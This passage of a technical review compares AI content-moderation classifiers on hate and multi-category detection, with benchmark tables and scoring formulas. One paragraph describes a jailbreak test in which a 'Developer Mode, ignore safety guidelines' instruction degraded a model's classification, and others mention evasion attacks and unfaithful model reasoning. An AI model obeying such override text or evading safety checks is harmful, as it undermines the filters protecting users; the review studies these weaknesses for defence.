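| Hate | 14.4% | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Sexual content | 13.0% | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| Vulgar language | 6.0% | 0.742 | 0.750 |
| Crime | 4.5% | 0.707 | 0.716 |

Hate was the most common of the harmful categories but had the lowest F1, so a shortage of examples can't be the main reason for its low score. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that judgements of hate are more subjective and depend more on context. But hate isn't the hardest category for every classifier. At the 5% false-alarm limit, Iris Content Guard caught a larger share of hate and harassment requests than of harmful requests overall.

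The researchers also compared their classifier with others on 3,000 random Polish prompts, using the any-flag rule for each classifier. The smaller Bielik Guard flagged 66 prompts correctly and 19 incorrectly. HerBERT-PL-Guard, a Polish classifier of the same size with 15 categories, flagged 65 correctly and 141 incorrectly. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's later input classifier, flagged 44 correctly and 279 incorrectly.

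The classifiers differ in their training data as well as in their number of categories, and people judged each one's flags by its own policy, so a correct flag for one could be a false alarm for another. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects, so the results don't show that fewer categories produce fewer false alarms. The researchers also checked only prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so nobody knows how many violations all of them missed.

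The first version of Bielik Guard flagged crime too readily, and the researchers recalibrated that category in a later version. On the 3,000 prompts, false alarms fell from 36 to 19, so this one category had caused about half of the filter's false alarms. Correct flags also fell, from 74 to 66. On a separate set consisting almost entirely of crime-related prompts, recall dropped from 70% to 56%.

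### Which comparisons isolate the design

The best-controlled experiments keep one trained model and change only how its scores become a verdict, as GLiGuard's developers did. These experiments don't show whether training on several categories together made the scores better or worse. Testing that would require training new models that differ only in whether they learn the categories together or separately.

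| Comparison | Differences besides the one of interest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: separate heads or one network for all scores | Number of parameters | Heads better, no figures |
| LionGuard 2: with or without a safe/unsafe head | None reported | Better with the head, no figures |
| GLiGuard: with or without category flags in the verdict | None | Average F1 up 0.7 points, but lower where tests include acceptable prompts |
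| Iris Content Guard: any category or the correct one | False-positive rate | Recall 78.6% or 75.3% |
| Opir: many tasks or only safe/unsafe | Base model, size and training data | Mixed |
| Bielik Guard and its rivals: few or many categories | Base model, training data and policy | Fewer false alarms with five categories, recall unknown |

Opir's results show how misleading the less controlled comparisons can be. The large English model trained on many tasks beat the small English model trained only to separate safe from unsafe, by 0.805 to 0.624. Among the multilingual models, the safe/unsafe version won by 0.720 to 0.686. The two pairs suggest opposite conclusions about training categories together, but the models in each pair also differed in base model and training data.

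Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, trained one model on up to six kinds of label, including safety, type of harm and personal data. It had an average F1 of 76.9, compared with 66.6 for the general-purpose model they started from. They didn't train a separate model for each kind of label, so the gain measures the value of safety training rather than of combining the labels in one model. They also compared two models with the same base and training data. The one that read the labels together with the text scored 73.8, and the one that read them separately scored 74.3. Reading the labels separately lets an operator process a fixed list once and reuse the result, apparently without losing accuracy.

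Tan and colleagues found much larger effects in controlled experiments on data and embeddings. With the same architecture, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, while public English data alone gave 45.3%. Changing only the embedding model reduced F1 on Singlish texts from 88.1% to as little as 44.6%. In a pilot on the same Singlish data, six heads on frozen embeddings scored 85.8% on RabakBench, and a fine-tuned Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters scored 89.8%. The heads took a minute to train, and Llama Guard took 16 hours.

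An operator with a limited budget should therefore collect labelled prompts from its own service before it experiments with the number of heads. In the missing experiment, researchers would use the same base model and prompts to train a model with a single safe/unsafe output, a shared model with separate heads and a separate model for hate. They would then compare recall on hate at the same overall false-positive rate. They would need enough hateful prompts to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

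## Experiments with language models that read a written policy

To compare a separate hate category with a combined one, an operator usually has to train new classifiers. With a model that reads a written policy, the operator only has to edit the prompt to include the hate policy alone or with the others. Developers have built models for both arrangements, but the best-known tests don't quite compare the two directly.

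### One prompt for all policies, or one call for each

Llama Guard, Meta's input classifier from 2023, checks every category in one prompt. The prompt contains a numbered list of categories, with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each, followed by the conversation and instructions for the answer. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, adds a second line with the numbers of the violated categories. Inan and colleagues put violence and hate into a single category, so the answer doesn't distinguish between them.

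The researchers wanted the model to follow the list of categories in the prompt instead of one it had memorised, so they altered some of the training examples. In some, they deleted categories that the text didn't violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model trained this way should label a question about buying drugs "safe" if the operator's policy doesn't mention drugs.

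Google's ShieldGemma checks a user's text against one policy per call. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt that contains the text, a single principle, such as a ban on hate, and a question about whether the text violates that principle. An operator who wants to check for hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content has to call the model four times.

Separate calls don't guarantee that a model will distinguish the categories. When Zeng and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4, it classified 76% of the hateful examples as harassment, which their policy defines as abuse of another individual. Their human raters gave more than one label to only 141 examples in the test set, so at most 16% of the 895 hateful ones had a second label. ShieldGemma was much better than GPT-4 at telling the categories apart, but it had been trained on similar examples.

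Google also tried to make ShieldGemma treat groups consistently. The developers used a language model to find words for groups, such as "Japanese", in the training texts and replace them with words for other groups of the same kind. Each new text kept the original label. They warn that ShieldGemma's answers may still depend on which group a text mentions.

### How a yes or no becomes a score

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. ShieldGemma's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75. The full formula is

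score = (P(yes)^(1/T) + α) ÷ (P(yes)^(1/T) + P(no)^(1/T) + 2α).

T is a temperature, as in temperature scaling, and α is a constant that pulls scores towards 0.5. Google's tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the simple ratio. With T = 2, the score of 0.75 would fall to 0.63.

Llama Guard's score is the probability that its first word is "unsafe", so one score covers the whole policy. The category numbers on the second line of its output have no scores. An operator who wants a stricter threshold for one category therefore has to send a prompt that lists only that category, and scoring every category this way takes one call for each.

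### What each extra call costs

Using a separate prompt for each policy adds relatively few tokens when the message is short, but many when it is long. Suppose an operator has eight policies of 500 tokens each. For a 100-token message, one combined prompt contains 4,100 tokens and eight separate prompts contain 4,800, or 17% more. For a 2,000-token document, the totals are 6,000 and 20,000.

A server can also save its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. If the policies come first, the model has to process only 100 more tokens for each new 100-token message with the combined prompt, compared with 800 for eight separate prompts. ShieldGemma's prompt puts the user's text before the policy, so a server can't reuse its computation for the policy on the next message.

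If the operator has enough hardware, separate calls can run at the same time, and the user waits only for the slowest. Otherwise the delays add up. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* reports that Roblox's model took about 870 milliseconds to read 770 tokens and write 20, so eight such calls in a row would take about seven seconds.

Using a smaller model can offset some of the added computation. ShieldGemma comes in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and on Google's own test prompts the smallest had an F1 of 0.825 and the largest 0.830. Six calls to the smallest version take less computation than one call to the largest. For models that reason at length, OpenAI instead reduces the number of calls by running small classifiers first.

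### Llama Guard's tests with single categories

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on one category at a time by listing only that category in the prompt. Texts that violated other categories counted as acceptable, so the model lost points if it flagged a drug request as sexual content. These are its results on prompts from Meta's own data, a quarter of which the researchers set aside for testing:

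| | Share of labelled prompts | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 48.4% | 0.945 |
| Criminal planning | 28.0% | 0.927 |
| Violence and hate | 12.5% | 0.857 |
| Controlled substances | 4.0% | 0.944 |
| Sexual content | 2.0% | 0.692 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 1.2% | 0.798 |
| Self-harm | 0.6% | 0.842 |

The overall score is the highest, but this doesn't show that the combined prompt works better, because the single categories are much harder tests. A classifier that scored prompts at random would have an AUPRC of about 0.48 for any violation and 0.006 for self-harm. Some category scores are also imprecise. The self-harm score, for example, depends on only about two dozen self-harm prompts. A fair comparison would check the same texts against the same hate policy, once alone and once alongside the other policies, and count the correct answers each time.

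The researchers also tested whether Llama Guard could apply another company's policy, using 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled. Its overall AUPRC was 0.837 with Meta's policy in the prompt. Replacing that policy with OpenAI's categories raised the score to 0.847, and adding two to four examples for each category raised it to 0.872. OpenAI's own service scored slightly lower, at 0.856.

Llama Guard's scores for individual categories were lower. Inan and colleagues explain that the model doesn't distinguish between hate, calls for violence against a group, and violence in general. Its training had merged these categories, and giving it separate definitions didn't fully undo that. A model may not follow a change to a written policy, even though the text is easy to change. Tests on the GMP benchmark showed the same failure.

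### OpenAI's test with several policies at once

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason about a policy before they classify a text. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave the models several policies in one prompt and asked them to classify each text under all of them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. A model that correctly identified hate and violence but wrongly added self-harm would get no credit for that text.

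The table compares this multi-policy accuracy with F1 on two sets that require only an overall verdict. Safety Reasoner is the model that OpenAI uses internally.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
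| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% accuracy understates how often the model is right about each policy, because exact matching requires it to be right about all of them at once. If errors were independent, a model would score 46.3% by being right about each policy 91% of the time with eight policies, or 77% of the time with three. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on each one from these results.

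The scoring also magnifies differences between models. With eight policies, the gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model it came from, would correspond to scores of about 91% and 87% on each policy, which is closer to the small gaps in F1.

The report has no results for the same policies sent one at a time, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by combining them in one prompt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that adding policies causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", but gives no figures. It recommends adding and removing policies to test the effect. It also suggests that a policy of 400 to 600 tokens works best, though the model can handle about 10,000. Eight policies of that length would fit in one prompt, but would make it several times longer than the suggested optimum.

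The guide's sample policy on spam gives each text two labels, one for what it contains and one for what the user is asking for. A similar hate policy could distinguish "Catholics are vermin" from "How do I get people to hate my Catholic neighbours?", which contains no abuse but asks for help spreading hatred. The guide also encourages operators to ask for a short explanation with each verdict. These explanations can help reviewers, but OpenAI warns in its technical report that the model's reasoning may include statements that don't reflect the policy it was given.

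### GOV.UK Chat: one call for cost and speed

In July 2024, the team behind GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website, had to choose between the two arrangements for checking the chatbot's answers. According to its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), adversarial testing had exposed problems the team didn't think it could solve by rewriting the chatbot's instructions.

Making several calls would be more transparent and flexible, since each check could use a different model. But it would also be slower, cost more and use up more of the team's request limits. One combined call would avoid these problems, but such a complex prompt might fail. The team also considered fine-tuning a model but decided against it.

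The team chose a single combined call to GPT-4o, which was cheaper and faster. Tests had shown "good results for accuracy", though the record contains no error rates. The team also had to meet the deadline for a live pilot.

The team left "order and hierarchy" for later investigation. This was reasonable at first, because the user saw the same message whichever check an answer failed.

The decision concerned outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about input classifiers. The team also made it for a closed pilot, where they were willing to accept some missed violations and worried more about false positives. A public service might reasonably have different priorities.

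Code outside the classifier's prompt can decide which violation takes priority. *SHIELD* (2025) describes a filter for models that accept both images and text. It assigns each category a fixed action and applies the most restrictive one when a prompt falls into several categories. For example, hate calls for a block and misinformation for a redirection to educational material, so the system blocks a prompt flagged as both. OpenAI instead advises operators to state in the policy which violation is dominant. Ordinary code applies a ranking the same way every time, whereas a language model may misread it. But SHIELD's ranking would still block a prompt flagged as hate even if another category called for referring the user to a helpline.

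### Newer models

#### A middle level for disputed content

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from Alibaba that can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial". To create the middle level, the developers split their training data in half. They trained a stricter and a more lenient model on each half, then used both to label the other half. They labeled a text controversial when the two models disagreed. An operator can treat such texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

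The developers compared versions of the 4-billion-parameter model trained with and without this level. These are some of their F1 scores on prompts:

| Test set | Without the level | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI's public test set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

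The choice of mode can raise or lower F1 by about 10 points. The developers' headline average for the largest model, 90.0 on English prompts, uses whichever mode scored higher on each test set. The average is 86.2 with strict mode throughout and 86.3 with loose mode, both below the 87.0 of an older rival, PolyGuard-Qwen. An operator would need its own labelled examples to know which mode to choose.

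The middle level is less useful for hate because Qwen3Guard puts hate speech, harassment and insults into one category, "unethical acts", along with defamation and several other things. An operator could be strict about controversial violence and lenient about this category, but couldn't be stricter about hate than about personal insults.

#### Roblox's own categories

Roblox Guard 1.0, from the gaming company Roblox, has 8 billion parameters and takes the list of categories in its prompt. Roblox's own list has 25 categories, with hate separate from threats, bullying and harassment. In the company's tests on a benchmark built around this list, the model had an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3.

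The developers attribute the 79.6% F1 to the model's ability to adapt, and say it needed no task-specific tuning. But a language model had written many of its training examples from Roblox's own policy. When the developers left out all the synthetic examples, F1 on the benchmark fell to 20.3%. Leaving them out also removed almost half of the training data, but scores on most public tests fell by less than 5 points. The model's result on the benchmark therefore seems to come mostly from training on examples based on Roblox's policy, and much less from reading the policy. An operator with a different policy shouldn't expect the same result.

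Each example in the benchmark is a chatbot answer paired with the prompt that produced it, and only 85 of the 2,872 examples involve hate. The model gives one verdict for the whole policy, so there is no separate score for hate.

#### Shieldstral: the policy as a question

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral that answers one yes/no question per call, such as "Does this message attack people because of their religion?" The score is again the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the text counts as a violation if the score is at least 0.5. The model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026).

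To teach the model to distinguish similar policies, the developers paired the same text with different questions. For example, they might pair a description of a beating with a question about physical violence, where the correct answer is "yes", and with a question about kidnapping, where it is "no". They also paired attacks on one group with questions about another. An operator could therefore ask whether a message attacks a specific group, such as Muslims, and record the group along with the verdict, but each group would require a separate call to the model.

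Mistral tested the model on 52 categories that differed from those in its training data. Its F1 score was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times as large and reasons at length before answering. Both models averaged 84.9% on general tests of text safety. These are Mistral's own figures, but they suggest that a small model can follow an unfamiliar policy nearly as well as a much larger one, and much faster.

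In a related experiment on a separate validation set, a version trained only on public data had an F1 of 61.1%, and adding the artificial pairs raised it to 84.4%. About 62% of the examples violated the policy in question, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 77%. This result needs more caution because the version trained only on public data scored below that.

The developers designed their test categories so that each text would fit exactly one. The test is therefore good at detecting when the model confuses neighbouring policies, but it can't show whether the model labels a threat against a mosque as both hate and violence.

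#### Several answers from one pass

Willner and Chakrabarti, who published the ranked hate policy in 2024, have since developed policy-reading models at the company Zentropi. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe one with 9 billion parameters that answers in under 200 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre processor. They trained it on contradictory examples so that it would learn to interpret a policy instead of memorising one.

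Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (October 2026) introduces a model that answers several policy questions at once. The company argues that operators using existing models must either put several questions in one prompt, where the answer to one can influence the answer to another, or make a separate call for each policy, so that cost and delay grow with the number of policies.

CoPE-B-S1 produces all its answers in one pass over the prompt, without writing any text. Zentropi says it trained the model to keep the answers independent, and that extra questions add little delay beyond the time needed to read them. Zentropi also built software that processes a fixed set of policies once and reuses the result for each new message.

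CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766 on Zentropi's own benchmark for following policies, compared with 0.634 for its predecessor. These scores don't measure whether the model's answer to one question affects its answers to the others. Zentropi suggests rerunning uncertain decisions separately when accuracy matters most, which implies that answering questions together can still reduce accuracy. An operator could check this on a few hundred labelled prompts by asking the hate question alone, then with the other questions, and comparing the number of errors.

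### An outside comparison of accuracy and delay

Most of these results come from the companies that built the models. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is an outside comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA. The firm says it did the analysis independently, but several of the models it tested are NVIDIA's.

Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public sets: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The firm averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight so that the large ToxicChat set wouldn't dominate. It also reported recall and the share of acceptable prompts that each model allowed. Some models caught more harmful prompts but blocked more acceptable ones, and the firm concluded that no single choice was best.

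The comparison reduces every answer to safe or unsafe, so it can't show which model is best at detecting hate. Models that accept a written policy, including gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma, each received a single policy covering many harms. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard put hate, harassment and threats on one line. ShieldGemma's broad policy had the title "No Dangerous Content", although Google trained the model to check narrower policies one at a time. It may therefore score higher with a separate call for each policy.

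To measure delay, Artificial Analysis sent each model 450 prompts, one at a time. All the models except OpenAI's moderation endpoint ran on similar NVIDIA processors, which makes their delays easier to compare than figures from different developers. OpenAI's endpoint is available only as an online service, so its delay also depends on the network and on OpenAI's hardware. Because the results are for one call per prompt, an operator who plans to check eight policies separately would have to measure the delay again with eight calls running at once.

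## Experiments on prompts that fall under several categories

A threat against families at a mosque is hate, violence and harassment at once, but many test sets label such a text only as unsafe, so a classifier can do well on them without finding more than one violation. *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines 13 datasets and keeps 106 subcategories of harm in its training data, but its test set of about 6,700 texts has only safe/unsafe labels because the original datasets define the subcategories inconsistently.

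### The GMP benchmark

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) built a test for texts that contain more than one type of violation. They collected short texts from public datasets and had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, combine pairs on related topics into single texts. People checked a tenth of the results. Three other language models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) then labelled every text under 12 categories. The researchers accepted a label set if at least two models agreed on it, and a human expert decided the rest.

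The test uses 1,400 texts chosen from about 5,155, with 420 safe and 980 unsafe. Of the unsafe texts, 793 (81%) have more than one label, and 681 of those have exactly two, as expected from merging texts in pairs. The table first lists the labels for attacks on a trait, such as race or age, and then the four other labels.

| Label | Unsafe texts with this label |
|---|---|
| Race or nationality | 339 |
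| Sexual orientation | 249 |
| Gender | 213 |
| Religion | 83 |
| Social class | 44 |
| Body-shaming | 44 |
| Disability | 40 |
| Age | 38 |
| Insult | 575 |
| Graphic violence | 123 |
| Sexual content | 122 |
| Drug abuse | 34 |

Attacks based on race or nationality make up over a third of the unsafe texts. Attacks based on religion make up 8%, and those based on disability or age make up about 4% each.

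Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.79 on this test but a macro-averaged F1 of only 0.54. The six most common categories account for 85% of the 1,904 labels, so the micro average mostly reflects performance on them. If Gemini's F1 averaged 0.80 on those six, for example, it would average 0.28 on the other six. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to rare harms such as drug abuse and discrimination against disabled people. But these harms have so few examples that a handful of disputed labels can also change the macro average noticeably.

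The researchers also measured coverage, the average share of an unsafe text's labels that a model finds. Coverage was 86% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4. Letting DeepSeek reason at length before answering reduced its coverage to 63% and increased the average time per text from about 10 seconds to 70. GLM-4.5 also did worse when it reasoned.

An input classifier reads text from people who may want to get past it. In a further experiment, the researchers put a sentence before each text telling DeepSeek to enter "Developer Mode" and ignore its safety guidelines. This made both kinds of error more common. Coverage fell to 64%, and the share of safe texts that DeepSeek correctly passed fell from 97% to 72%.

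### Rules that change with the setting

GMP's other test measures whether a model can follow rules that differ between services. Each rule combines one of five actions, such as insult or hate, with one of ten targets, such as religion or people in general. The model receives a text and a list of forbidden combinations, and must allow everything that isn't on the list.

The researchers wrote separate rules for four imaginary settings: shopping reviews, an esports chat, news comments and a coding forum. The rules for shopping reviews forbid insults of any kind. Those for the esports chat allow ordinary insults but forbid insults based on gender and hate based on religion or sexual orientation. They don't forbid hate based on nationality. Few real operators would accept that omission, but the experiment tests whether the model follows the rules it receives. The same 2,000 texts appear in all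 four settings, with a separate set of correct answers for each.

The six models whose results the researchers break down by setting had F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.78 on the shopping rules, but only 0.42 to 0.48 on the coding forum rules. Some errors came from applying a general idea of harm instead of the rules. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 flagged as prejudice a text claiming that a millennial can't deal with people except by phone, but the esports rules allow the text because they don't mention age. Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised average F1 by 0.03 overall and by 0.07 on the coding rules.

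Dong and colleagues blame the low scores in the esports setting partly on informal slang, which can't be right if every setting uses the same texts. They also note that GPT-4.1's precision fell from 0.72 on the shopping rules to 0.51 on the esports rules. But violations are more common under the shopping rules, the only ones that forbid general insults outright (591 of the 2,000 texts contain them). A flag is therefore more likely to be correct there even if the model applies both sets of rules equally well.

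### Limits of merged texts and machine labels

Merging two texts often puts two violations next to each other, whereas in the mosque threat the same few words are both hateful and violent. A model could be good at finding two separate violations in a merged text and still assign only one label to the threat. The original texts also include many social media comments and written stereotypes, and people don't usually phrase requests to a chatbot that way.

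The researchers defend the design by measuring how similar the texts in different categories are. Average similarity was 40% higher among texts with several labels than among those with one, which they take as evidence that real violations overlap. But a text with two labels counts towards both categories, so merging texts would raise this measure even if the violations never occurred together in practice.

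The labels have problems too. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 voted on the correct answers, which probably gave them an advantage when they were tested. They were among the highest scorers, but their macro F1 scores were still only 0.57 and 0.58, so some of the rare labels may be unreliable.

Two of the paper's examples support this suspicion. One is an antisemitic joke that refers to a sex act, and its official labels are religion and gender. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged sexual content instead of gender, which fits the written definitions better. The other is a statement that white Americans "don't just breed and fight pitbulls to make money for drugs." Its labels include drug abuse, a category for text that encourages, glorifies or explains illegal drug use or dealing. The statement does none of these, but the three models lost credit for leaving the label out.

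GMP is therefore good evidence that models disagree with its labels more often in rare categories, but weaker evidence of how often they miss a real second violation in a prompt. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Overlap in texts that nobody merged

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, offer a more realistic estimate of how often categories overlap. They collected 32,460 texts and conversations from nine existing datasets and relabelled them under 15 categories. Three language models agreed completely on the labels for 20,133, and people decided the labels for the other 12,327. About 35% of the unsafe examples fell into several categories, less than half of GMP's share. The figure depends on the list of categories, and they had already merged some that often occur together, including hate speech and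 discrimination.

They trained several existing classifiers on most of this collection and tested them on the rest. The classifiers were much better at recognising unsafe content (typically an F1 of about 90%) than at naming all the right categories (typically a macro F1 of about 70%).

The researchers also tested whether separate models would help. In their system, RouteGuard, one model reads the text and sends it to any of five specialist models, including one for physical harm and one for social risks. The system then combines the categories the specialists find. A text can go to several specialists, but if the first model misses an area of harm, the specialist for that area does not receive the text.

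| Classifier | F1, unsafe | Macro F1, categories | Macro F1, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 91.3% | 70.5% | 19.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 90.5% | 68.8% | 28.9% |
| RouteGuard, 8-billion-parameter router | 91.5% | 71.0% | 30.4% |

RouteGuard was barely better than a single model on familiar sources. On two sources left out of the training data, it did far better than Qwen3Guard, the model the researchers built it from, but only slightly better than Llama Guard 3. RouteGuard's macro F1 was 67.8% with a router of 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 62.7% for a single Qwen3Guard of that size. That comparison favours RouteGuard, which has five specialists of the same size as well as the router. These results suggest that interference between categories, which Mo and colleagues argue harms a single model, has only a small effect when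 the model is large and the data are familiar.

### R²-Guard: rules that link the categories

Overlap between categories can also be evidence. If a prompt probably contains a hateful threat, it probably contains hate too, even if the hate classifier gave it a low score. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) describes a system that uses such relationships to combine scores. It takes a score for each category from existing classifiers, along with a score for "unsafe", and applies logical rules to them. Direct rules link a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". Indirect rules link categories to each other, such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". Each rule has a weight that determines how much it counts.

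The calculation, known as a Markov logic network, covers every possible combination of true and false answers. Each combination is called a possible world. If pᵢ is the score for statement i, the value of a world is

(product of pᵢ for each true statement and 1 − pᵢ for each false one) × e^(total weight of the rules that hold in that world).

The final probability is the total value of the worlds in which the prompt is unsafe, divided by the total value of all worlds.

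Suppose a prompt scores 0.6 for hate and 0.4 for unsafe, and the only rule is "hate implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. The rule fails only in the world where the prompt is hateful but not unsafe. It multiplies the values of the other three worlds by e², or about 7.39.

| World | From the scores | Does the rule hold? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful, not unsafe | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Yes | 1.773 |
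| Not hateful, unsafe | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Yes | 1.182 |
| Hateful, not unsafe | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | No | 0.360 |
| Hateful, unsafe | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Yes | 1.773 |

The two unsafe worlds have a total value of 2.956 out of 5.089, so the unsafe probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule changes the decision from pass to flag. A larger weight would raise the probability further, but never above 0.625.

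Under the rule, a low unsafe score also lowers the probability of hate. Adding up the two hateful worlds gives 0.42, down from the original score of 0.6. An operator that needs the hate score for a priority rule should therefore keep the original score as well.

With several direct rules, R²-Guard can combine weak signals into a higher unsafe score. If ten categories each score 0.1 and each has its own rule with a weight of 2, an unsafe score of 0.4 rises to 0.62. An any-flag rule with a threshold of 0.5 would miss this prompt. Combining the scores is an advantage if they are separate pieces of evidence. But the formula multiplies them as if they were independent, so if the word "Muslim" wrongly raises the scores of several classifiers, R²-Guard counts the same mistake several times.

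#### What the rules contributed

In the final version of *R2-Guard*, Kang and Li (2025) used 35 direct rules and 17 indirect ones. They tested the system on six text datasets against eleven other classifiers and methods. The main baseline took the highest category score from the same underlying classifiers, so it differed from R2-Guard only in how it combined the scores.

| Method | Average AUPRC |
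|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.733 |
| Llama Guard | 0.772 |
| Highest category score | 0.833 |
| Direct rules only | 0.841 |
| Direct and indirect rules | 0.882 |

In the 2024 version, the averages were 0.816 for the highest score and 0.869 for R²-Guard. The gain came disproportionately from TwinSafety, a set of difficult examples that Kang and Li wrote, where AUPRC rose from 0.642 to 0.780, while the average on the other five sets rose from 0.871 to 0.902. Developers have since replaced many of the classifiers in these comparisons, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

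Judging by the table, direct rules alone seem to have helped little, and most of the improvement seems to have come from adding the links between categories. The exact weights seem to matter less. On OpenAI's test set, giving every rule a weight of 10 produced an AUPRC of 0.931, slightly better than the 0.927 from weights trained on simulated scores.

Another result casts doubt on whether the rules account for the whole gain. According to the formula, neither indirect rules alone nor rules with a weight of zero can change the unsafe score, so the two settings should perform identically. But on OpenAI's test set, Kang and Li report an AUPRC of 0.275 with indirect rules alone and 0.854 with zero weights. Something other than the rules must have differed between those experiments, perhaps the starting score for "unsafe", and it may have affected the other comparisons too.

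R²-Guard also detected an average of 98.6% of harmful prompts in a test that included several attacks designed to evade classifiers, compared with 74.7% for the highest-score method. But every prompt in that test was harmful, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. Direct rules with positive weights can only raise the unsafe score, which makes false alarms more likely at a fixed threshold. The researchers don't give a false-positive rate for the threshold they used. Two other attacks, which reword the whole prompt, reduced detection to 58% and 37%.

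#### The cost of considering every world

The number of worlds doubles with each added category. A system with 20 categories and an unsafe verdict has 2²¹ worlds, or about 2.1 million. Kang and Li propose grouping related categories, calculating the result for one group at a time and passing the updated unsafe score to the next. With five groups of four categories, each group has 2⁵, or 32, worlds, which makes 160 in total.

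Dividing the categories into groups reduced the calculation time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text without lowering the average AUPRC. Llama Guard took 1.34 seconds when it supplied some of the scores, so the logic added less than 1% to the time. The disadvantage is that a rule can't directly link categories in different groups, such as hate and violence if they are separated.

### A later system that acts on the strongest rule

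In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related design. A language model estimates the probability of statements such as "the user's request is harmful" and "the answer is a refusal". A program written in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities, then calculates how strongly each rule applies. The system acts on the strongest rule instead of a combined total, which avoids adding up weak signals. It checks for unsafe answers first, and for unnecessary refusals only if no safety rule reaches the threshold.

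PL-Guard evaluates a prompt together with the chatbot's draft answer, so it is an output check, but an input classifier could use the same method. The researchers tested PL-Guard on all 450 prompts in XSTest, 200 of which are unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the chatbot's instructions | 0.0% | 33.2% |
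| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers but refused 23 more safe prompts. Chatterji and colleagues consider this reasonable because a harmful answer is worse than a refusal. That may be true when comparing one of each, but most services receive far more safe prompts than unsafe ones, so the extra refusals would outnumber the prevented harms by much more than two to one.

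Increasing the number of statements from 4 to 16 reduced harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5% and refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%. These differences are three and five prompts, respectively, so they could be due to chance. Increasing the number to 24 changed neither rate. The experiment measured only the final answers, not whether the system recognised every category that a prompt violated.

### When a missed second label matters

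If a flag in any category blocks the prompt, one correct label is usually enough. Suppose a classifier has an 80% chance of recognising each of two violations in a prompt, and its misses are independent. It would block 96% of such prompts, because it would find at least one violation, but it would score only 64% on a test that requires both labels.

Even the decision to block a prompt can depend on whether it gets a second label. If a game developer relaxes the filter on violence but not the one on hate, racist threats that the classifier labels only as violence will get through.

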